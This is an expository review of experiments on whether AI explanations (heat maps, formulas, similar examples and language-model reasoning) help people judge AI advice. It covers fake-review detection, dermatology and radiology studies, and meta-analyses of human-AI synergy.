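Researchers often conclude from such experiments that people are biased or rely on AI too much. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that this conclusion is justified only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, how the researchers will score their decisions, and enough about how the evidence relates to the outcome to estimate the probabilities. If someone takes an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely, a dry day doesn't show that the decision was bad.

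One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see the details of a flight, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed and "the model's confidence in its prediction", and lose 50 cents for each wrong choice. Some also see an explanation, and they follow wrong advice more often. The imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But they never told participants how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure took account of the prediction as well as the flight's details, so even a perfectly rational participant would have had to guess the chance of a delay.

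Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the task had right answers and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and 7 did so in all conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged the answers by a different rule from the one they had used to reward participants.

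Many researchers would reply that loan officers and doctors don't get such information either, so leaving it out makes an experiment more realistic. Hullman, Kale and Hartline answer that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than at work. If the instructions leave gaps, participants fill them in different ways, and there is no reason to expect their decisions, taken together, to resemble those of loan officers in a bank.

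Their criticism does not invalidate comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If people with explanations follow more wrong advice than people without, the explanations caused the difference, whatever participants knew. But that difference alone does not show that participants should have decided otherwise. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, for example, participants did two practice reviews with feedback, but nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Someone who assumed it was usually right would have been correct about the AI in general, but would still have scored badly on the 16 reviews, where it was right only half the time.

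## What do experiments with feature scores, heat maps and examples find?

Around 2018, computer scientists began to test explanations on people who were making decisions. In some early experiments, people gave more correct answers when the AI explained its advice than when it gave only a prediction. Most of that advantage disappeared when researchers later used tasks in which people could not improve much by simply agreeing with the AI more often.

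### Real and random heat maps

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other online workers had written the fake ones. Each group had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every right answer. The AI, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

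| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heat map | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heat map marked the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake". It raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone. To test whether people used its content, Lai and Tan gave another group heat maps that marked random words. These also made people follow the model significantly more often than the prediction alone did. People followed 73.4% of the predictions with random heat maps and 78.7% with real ones. Hullman and colleagues later reanalysed the data and put the gain in accuracy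 at 10 percentage points for real heat maps and 7 for random ones.

Lai and Tan take the difference between real and random heat maps as a sign that people got something useful from the real weights. Perhaps they did, but compliance could produce much the same numbers. With a model that is right 87% of the time, 5.3 points of extra agreement, spread at random over right and wrong predictions, would add about 4 points of accuracy, and the observed difference was 3. The published figures also imply that people with real heat maps followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a gap that was not statistically significant. (With random heat maps, oddly, the gap was significant.)

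One sentence about the model's accuracy helped at least as much as a heat map. But even when the sentence falsely claimed that the model was only 50% accurate, people followed the model more often than those who saw no such sentence. The effect went away when Lai and Tan added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". So a bank that wants its officers to know how accurate the software is should word the statement carefully.

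Lai and Tan also tried showing explanations without the prediction. These helped only slightly, and even that may have been just because participants had seen three practice reviews. One participant had noticed that the fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern in the others.

### Showing people the whole model

A heat map gives only a partial account of a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested interpretability by showing some participants a model's entire formula. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for ordinary ones, the same predictions, so any difference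 in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. As expected, people who saw it were the best at working out what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though copying the model would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, but this didn't change their estimates.

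The last apartment in the test was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula had the information to notice the error, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who couldn't see it. The second experiment divided all prices by ten, to match typical American homes, and found the same result.

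The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Or people may have stuck too closely to a high figure of their own, since they had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price, and those with the formula guessed it well. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those with the formula then did no worse than the others, which fits both explanations. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing, and people with the formula again did worse, so the guesses cannot fully explain the result. Some participants in that experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

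In the first two experiments, people were worse at predicting the model's output with the eight-feature formula, which gave them the most information, than with any other version. Their own price estimates were also less accurate with it.

The participants were laypeople working with one linear model, and estate agents might well have spotted the extra bathrooms. But the experiments show that someone can pass a test of interpretability and still miss an error that follows directly from the formula. The researchers found the error by reading the formula. They saw the large value for bathrooms, realised it would cause errors, and designed the unusual apartments around it. This supports Rudin's case for readable models for developers and auditors, but it gives less reason to expect that an officer who sees the formula next to every application will catch the model's mistakes.

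### When the AI is no better than the people

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that in almost all the earlier experiments that reported benefits from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the participants and would have done better alone than the two did together. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals, for example, people were right 46% of the time alone, the AI 75%, and the two together 74%. In such a task, people improve just by following the AI's advice, so an explanation that is merely persuasive will look useful.

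Bansal and colleagues therefore measured how accurate people were alone and picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of that answer, or explanations of the AI's top two answers. The explanations came from either the AI or human experts.

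In every group, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which explained only the AI's top answer when the AI was confident and also explained its second choice when it was not. This did not significantly improve the results, though there were hints that it moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

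*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result from an experiment with three groups: people with no AI, people given AI predictions, and people given predictions with explanations. Predictions tended to help people compared with having no AI, but adding explanations brought no specific improvement. Without the group given only predictions, the benefit of the predictions could have been wrongly attributed to the explanations.

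Hullman and colleagues used their framework to ask why heat maps had added 10 points for fake hotel reviews but nothing for book and beer reviews. The table shows each explanation's behavioral value, measured in accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map | +10 points (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points (4 to 11) |
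| Fake hotel reviews | Random heat map | +7 points (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four types of explanation | 0 to +1 point |
| Beer reviews | Four types of explanation | −2 to 0 points |

People are bad at recognising fake reviews. An ideal decision-maker who saw only participants' own judgements would have gained only about a fifth of what the full text of the reviews had to offer. The explanations could supply some of the rest. Seeing just the highlighted words, or just the similar reviews, would have provided roughly 26% to 39% of the useful information that people's judgements lacked. (An ideal reader of the full text would still have gained nothing from them, as Proposition 1 implies.)

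With the book and beer reviews, the highlighted words also contained plenty of information about the right answer, and for one type of explanation they contained about half of what the text could offer. But readers already know, for example, that "delicious" is a good sign in a beer review. Except with one type of explanation for book reviews, people's own judgements already reflected almost all the information in the highlights. Hullman and colleagues point out that the experimenters could have discovered this beforehand by testing a few people without explanations.

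This shows where there was room for improvement, but not that people improved by using the information in the heat maps. The 7-point gain from random heat maps suggests that they mostly did not. The experiments also differ in two other ways that would produce the same pattern. Following the AI's advice helps far more with the hotel reviews, where the AI is much better than people. Also, Lai and Tan's comparison group saw only a prediction, while Bansal and colleagues' could see the AI's confidence, which may already have given people much of the help they could get.

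### Similar cases instead of highlighted features

Examples of similar cases might work better than heat maps, since people often reason by comparing one case with another. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared the two in an experiment where 274 people identified birds in photographs with the help of reference pictures. The heat maps came from SHAP, and the examples were the two training photographs that the network treated as most similar to the new one. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs, so it was about as accurate as the participants.

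| | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heat map | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with heat maps | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups ended up more accurate than the AI, and no form of explanation beat prediction-only advice. Examples made people more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. People who saw examples, with or without heat maps on them, switched to right advice more often than people who saw heat maps alone, but they also gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than people without explanations. The low rate of switching to right advice among people who saw only heat maps could be due to chance.

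In the second part of the experiment, participants guessed which species the AI would name, using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had picked, people who saw examples guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw heat maps. By this test, examples made the AI easier to understand. But they may also have made its mistakes more convincing, because seeing two photographs of the wrong species that look a lot like the bird in question gives people some reason to believe the AI. Casolin and colleagues doubt that the test measured understanding, since people could predict the AI's answer without knowing the reason for it.

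In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they were shown examples (photographs of similar meals) than when they were shown lists of ingredients. Probably no one form of explanation is better in general.

### Explanations that highlight gender

A heat map can also show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. If people react to that, explanations could make decisions fairer even where they don't make them more accurate. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024) by asking people to infer someone's occupation from a short biography. Some explanations highlighted words that obviously indicated gender and had nothing to do with the job, while others highlighted words that looked relevant to it.

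When the highlighted words were about gender, people overrode the AI more, which counteracted its stereotyped recommendations. When the words looked relevant, people went along with the AI, including its stereotyped errors. In both cases, the explanations changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. A model can pick up gender from words that seem unrelated to it, so a heat map of such words may reassure people about a model that still discriminates.

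In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations that express a criterion of fairness. The explanations slightly improved participants' performance but did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's advice. Participants seem to have moved towards whichever values the explanations expressed, so a designer who picks a fairness criterion may also be picking which way people's decisions shift. That could make decisions more consistent across officials, but it would improve them only if the criterion is a good one.

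### What the experiments show when pooled

Experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell a real effect from a quirk of the task. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments by converting them to a common scale, usually the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

An early meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but that explanations had no effect compared with AI predictions alone. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), the meta-analysis covered 44 studies from only 9 papers, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

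Haag included three times as many papers, with 33 studies in total. Every study had a separate group for each kind of support and used tasks with right and wrong answers, which rules out price estimates like those for the New York apartments.

| Comparison | Participants | Difference in accuracy, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
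| Explained advice against AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

A difference of 0.09 is very small. In Casolin and colleagues' group without explanations, the standard deviation of final accuracy was about 19 percentage points. If that is typical, explanations add about 1.7 points, or one more right answer in every 60 decisions. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than one without them about 52 or 53 times out of 100.

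Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for instance, whether the researchers really assigned people to groups at random. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The gain of 0.05 was not statistically significant, but its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so the low-risk studies are still compatible with a gain of 0.09. Leaving out only the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain to 0.07, which was just short of significance (p = 0.06). By contrast, the benefit of explained advice over no AI did not shrink in the better studies.

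The form of explanation made no significant difference. Feature scores and heat maps added 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the three intervals overlap a great deal. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the mental work a task requires. A counterfactual does little for someone who has to sort cases quickly, but it might help someone trying to learn how the outcomes come about. This is plausible and would explain why the same form helps in one experiment and not in another, but the pooled data do not test it.

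Haag's figures measure accuracy, not how well people told good advice from bad. The gain of 0.09 may therefore come partly from people following the AI more often, and it does not show that explanations helped them recognise wrong advice. The gain may also be smaller than it would have been over predictions alone, because some of the groups without explanations saw the AI's confidence.

### A small gain and a team that underperforms

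In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled a wider range of experiments and came to a conclusion that sounds worse. People with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not help. The data consisted of 370 effect sizes from 74 papers. An effect size is the result of one comparison, and one paper can contribute many of them. (Some later work, including Hullman and colleagues', wrongly cites this as 370 studies.)

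Explanations can bring a small gain even when synergy is negative, because the two results come from different comparisons. In Lai and Tan's study, people with heat maps were right 72.5% of the time, almost 11 points more than people with prediction-only advice (61.9%) and 21 points more than people without any AI (51.1%). They were still more than 14 points less accurate than the model alone (87%).

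Bansal and colleagues found the reverse, with positive synergy in every group but no gain from explanations. For a bank that has already decided to leave final decisions to its officers, the comparison with prediction-only advice is more useful because it shows what adding explanations would change. Synergy matters more if the bank is still considering whether to let the software decide by itself.

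Synergy also depends heavily on whether people or the AI perform better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it was positive when people did and negative when the AI did. A person who only partly follows a much better adviser will usually do worse than the adviser alone, and explanations would have to be extremely good to prevent that.

### Feedback on the right answer

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers for anything that would help people learn. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included groups that received *outcome feedback*, meaning they were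 told the right answer after each case.

Researchers sometimes withhold feedback deliberately. Casolin and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate they were until the end, because this could have changed how much they trusted the AI from one photograph to the next. Withholding feedback keeps such changes from distorting the comparison between explanations, but it also prevents people from learning when the AI tends to be wrong, which they need to know.

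Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback:

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The figures are again in standard deviations, with 95% intervals, and a positive number means synergy. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when people got feedback and with clearly negative synergy when they did not. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This fits the overtime example, in which the explanation did little to help an officer who did not know how often such applicants repaid.

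The evidence for this is still thin. The positive figure of 0.30 rests on only 24 effect sizes, against 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so the result is only a correlation, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers may give feedback mostly in tasks that are easy to learn, or that people already do well compared with the AI, and either would raise synergy by itself. But the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time, which makes some of these alternatives less likely.

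Feedback also has to cover cases like the ones people will later judge. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments before the test and saw the actual sale price of each. This taught them something about ordinary apartments but evidently did not prepare them for one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom.

Berger and colleagues expect people to learn little from feedback that is noisy or late. Feedback in lending is often late because a borrower may take years to repay or default, and it never comes for refused applicants. A bank could partly avoid this problem by letting loan officers practise on old loans whose outcomes it already knows.

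## What do written explanations from language models do to users' judgment?

Written explanations are much easier to follow than a list of scores or a heat map, but a language model can write equally fluent ones for wrong recommendations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an image classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The language model GPT-4V justified this prediction by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a reader without medical training had little reason to doubt the explanation.

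Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, use a formula to model the danger of persuasive explanations. Reading an explanation multiplies a person's estimate of the odds that the recommendation is right by exp(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway that person. Suppose a loan officer has no view of her own about an applicant and knows that the software is right 80% of the time, so she puts the odds that its recommendation is right at 4 to 1. If a fluent explanation doubles those odds to 8 to 1, her confidence rises to 89%.

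If a model's explanations seem as good for wrong recommendations as for correct ones, they only make a loan officer more likely to follow whatever it recommends. To help her tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, the explanations would have to seem worse when the recommendation is wrong, for example because they mention a debt that isn't in the applicant's file.

### More influence, whether the AI is right or wrong

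Xu and colleagues tested 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI's help. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence, and some people also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate people were with each kind of help than without the AI.

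| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the methods compared, written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, the figures imply that people followed right advice 4.8 points more often than with the prediction alone, and wrong advice 6.5 points more often, so the explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Written explanations still had the best overall result because the AI was right in five cases out of six, but the overall differences between the methods could be due to chance.

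Khanna and colleagues found a similar pattern among 257 Chinese medical students, who chose drugs for 15 patients. For each patient, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Half of them also saw an explanation. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time. When it was right, explanations raised the average probability that students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. (An undated draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, but those figures don't add up to the overall gain of 3.2 points that it reports.)

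The effect was largest where the student and GPT-4o disagreed at first. In those cases, explanations made students give up right answers about as much as wrong ones. They raised the final probability of the correct drug from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student was wrong and GPT-4o was right, and lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student was right and GPT-4o was wrong.

The students overestimated GPT-4o's accuracy even without explanations. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think GPT-4o was to change their mind as much as the real students did. When the recommendation was right, this implied accuracy was 84% without explanations and 88% with them, while GPT-4o's true accuracy was 73%.

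Some students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. This was expected to make them more careful, but explanations of wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes people too certain even when the advice states its uncertainty. But both figures have wide margins of error, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

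*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a milder version of the same result with used-car prices. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. So appropriate reliance rose slightly because people followed the AI more often, and they would have done better still by always following it.

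Some participants also saw what GPT-5.1 concluded from the car's photographs alone and from its specifications alone. Seeing these conclusions conflict did not change people's decisions, although it could have warned them to look more closely. When the conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right about 75% of them whether the conclusions agreed or not. Showing the separate conclusions reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

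Feedback did not solve the problem in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 320 people predicted from short descriptions whether a student would pass a class, or whether a person earned more than a certain income, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

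Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The extremely persuasive explanations had less influence than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found them exaggerated. Berger and colleagues had found that explanations were associated with better results in studies that gave feedback, but feedback on 20 decisions was evidently not enough here.

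### Why people miss bad reasoning

Readers could protect themselves if they noticed flaws in an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using moral judgments about a picture and a short text. An AI explained each judgment step by step, and the researchers planted errors in some of the explanations. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and then said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

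| Planted error | Participants who said there was an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People are much better at noticing errors in the text than omissions. The 39.4% figure for missing steps even overstates how often people notice them, since 15.5% of people also reported errors in flawless explanations. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered explanations from six models that Park and colleagues checked, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of them. Participants had to answer a direct question about errors, so people who read such explanations at work may well notice fewer.

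Participants who missed a planted error trusted the AI about as much as those who read an explanation without errors. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 3.12 among participants who missed the error and 1.99 among those who noticed it. Noticing an error probably lowers trust, but people who disagreed with the verdict may also have looked harder for mistakes.

Confident wording made people less critical. They reported an error in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "without doubt" and in 50.4% of those with words such as "perhaps". Their trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues did not include a group that saw no explanations, so their experiment can show which flaws people notice, but not whether explanations make people rely on the AI more.

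In one study, lay people who looked at skin photographs were not very critical of the AI's written explanations. Dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and when the AI was right, people did better with poor written explanations than with poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar images, so the text evidently didn't need to be good to persuade them. According to Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people even found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

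An explanation can mislead without containing an error. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with help from an AI. When the AI's advice was wrong, correct explanations misled them into agreeing with it. For instance, an explanation might correctly point out a shadow on the lung and make a wrong diagnosis of that shadow more believable. Checking each statement in the explanation against the image would not reveal the mistake.

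Written explanations may do beginners more harm than good. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 inexperienced medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Does medical training protect people?

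Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without the AI, the first diagnosis they listed was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, whatever form of explanation they saw. Doctors who saw only the prediction improved by 25.8 points and those who saw written explanations by 17.7, but this difference could be due to chance.

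*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI, Xu attributes the doctors' resilience to their expertise. A doctor can compare an explanation with what they already know, but a less experienced reader may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

This is plausible, but the doctors' accuracy is weak evidence for it. When people are right only 11.5% of the time, wrong advice from the AI can barely lower their accuracy. A convincing explanation could mislead a doctor into replacing one wrong diagnosis with another, and their accuracy would stay the same. The doctors also made poor use of correct advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but even with its help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time.

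The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Experience therefore seems to have made the doctors less likely to follow the AI, but it is unclear whether it also made them better at judging when to follow it. Written explanations did help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better than it did without the AI.

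In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, knowledge offered students little protection against explanations of wrong advice. Those who knew a lot but were unsure of their answers lost the most, 12.4 points. They had many right answers to lose, unlike the doctors with their 11.5%.

**Seeing the AI's answer first.** Half of the experiment by Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see the AI's diagnosis. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Others saw the AI's diagnosis first, made their decision, and then reconsidered it with the AI's diagnosis hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but Xu and colleagues report that seeing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

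Seeing the AI's output first also seemed to make people more deferential. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 points.

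For doctors, however, this measure doesn't distinguish deferring to the AI from finding the cases hard. Each doctor saw two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. If these were as hard as the others, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 74% chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. Spillner and colleagues also found the opposite effect of order in their experiment on student dropouts, where people who decided first accepted more wrong advice. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first may still be sensible, but these experiments don't establish whether it is.

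### Three formats for radiologists

The most favourable result for written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

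Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, outperforming the group without AI by 12.2 points, the group given the list by 9.7 and the group given short answers by 7.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the detailed reasoning helped the radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

But GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it had to reason step by step. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the short answers, so better advice alone could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. How often radiologists followed the advice also suggests that they weren't much better at catching mistakes:

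| | First diagnosis right | Followed when diagnosis and reasons were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's right advice almost equally often whether it gave short answers or step-by-step explanations, and the same was true of its wrong advice. The formats differed mainly when GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with faulty reasons. Radiologists then followed its advice 81.2% of the time with short answers and 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations.

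Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for GPT-4's varying accuracy in two ways. Step-by-step explanations kept their advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were right. They had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. The researchers point out that this second test leaves out the cases where AI support made the biggest difference. But it is the fairer comparison, because every group had equally good advice.

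The short answers averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason, so the experiment mostly compares long explanations with short ones rather than with predictions alone.

The poor result for the list is more convincing. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed the first one 80% of the time when both it and the reasons given for it were wrong, even though a list looks like a safeguard against jumping to conclusions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so people stop thinking of others.

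### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided reasons persuade people too easily, a language model could also give reasons against its own answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with five groups of 25 high school graduates, who judged answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong.

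| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

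In Palod and colleagues' study, every group given an explanation was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group given none, and the group shown the full reasoning trace did as well as the group shown the two-sided explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanations helped.

People who saw the full trace accepted 64.5% of all answers. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted 57.3%, the same share as those who saw only the answer. A two-sided explanation therefore seems preferable where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, such as when a bank lends to someone who won't repay.

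Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so even the difference between 6 and 21 points could be due to chance, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for it. The experiment justifies testing two-sided explanations on more people, but not yet adopting them.

A reasoning trace might help people because it can look bad. Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful, but only 56.5% of the traces. They accepted just 35.6% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and judged 66.7% of those answers correctly because most of them were wrong. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, but judged only 55.8% correctly. So a muddled trace can be a sign that the answer is wrong, whether or not the trace is faithful to what the model did. People lose this sign when a second model writes a neat argument for the same answer.

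How much people could check for themselves also mattered. When participants said they knew the solution immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, so an explanation could add little. When participants said they couldn't solve the problem, this fell to 46.7%, compared with 58.9% for those who saw a full trace and 56.7% for those who saw both sides. These subgroups are small. Written explanations helped in one experiment with questions from a law school admission test, where people can't easily find an answer themselves but can verify a reason once they see it. Lay people looking at a mole are less able to check an explanation, because they can see that the mole's halves don't match but not whether it is asymmetrical in the way that matters.

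### How accurate the AI has to be

These experiments allow a rough estimate of how often an AI must be right for the extra compliance to help more than it harms. Compared with predictions alone, written explanations gained the lay people who judged moles 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost them 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the gains and losses would balance when the AI was right 58% of the time. Khanna and colleagues' medical students gained 6.3 points and lost 4.9, so their break-even point would be 44%. In both experiments, the AI's accuracy was well above the break-even point.

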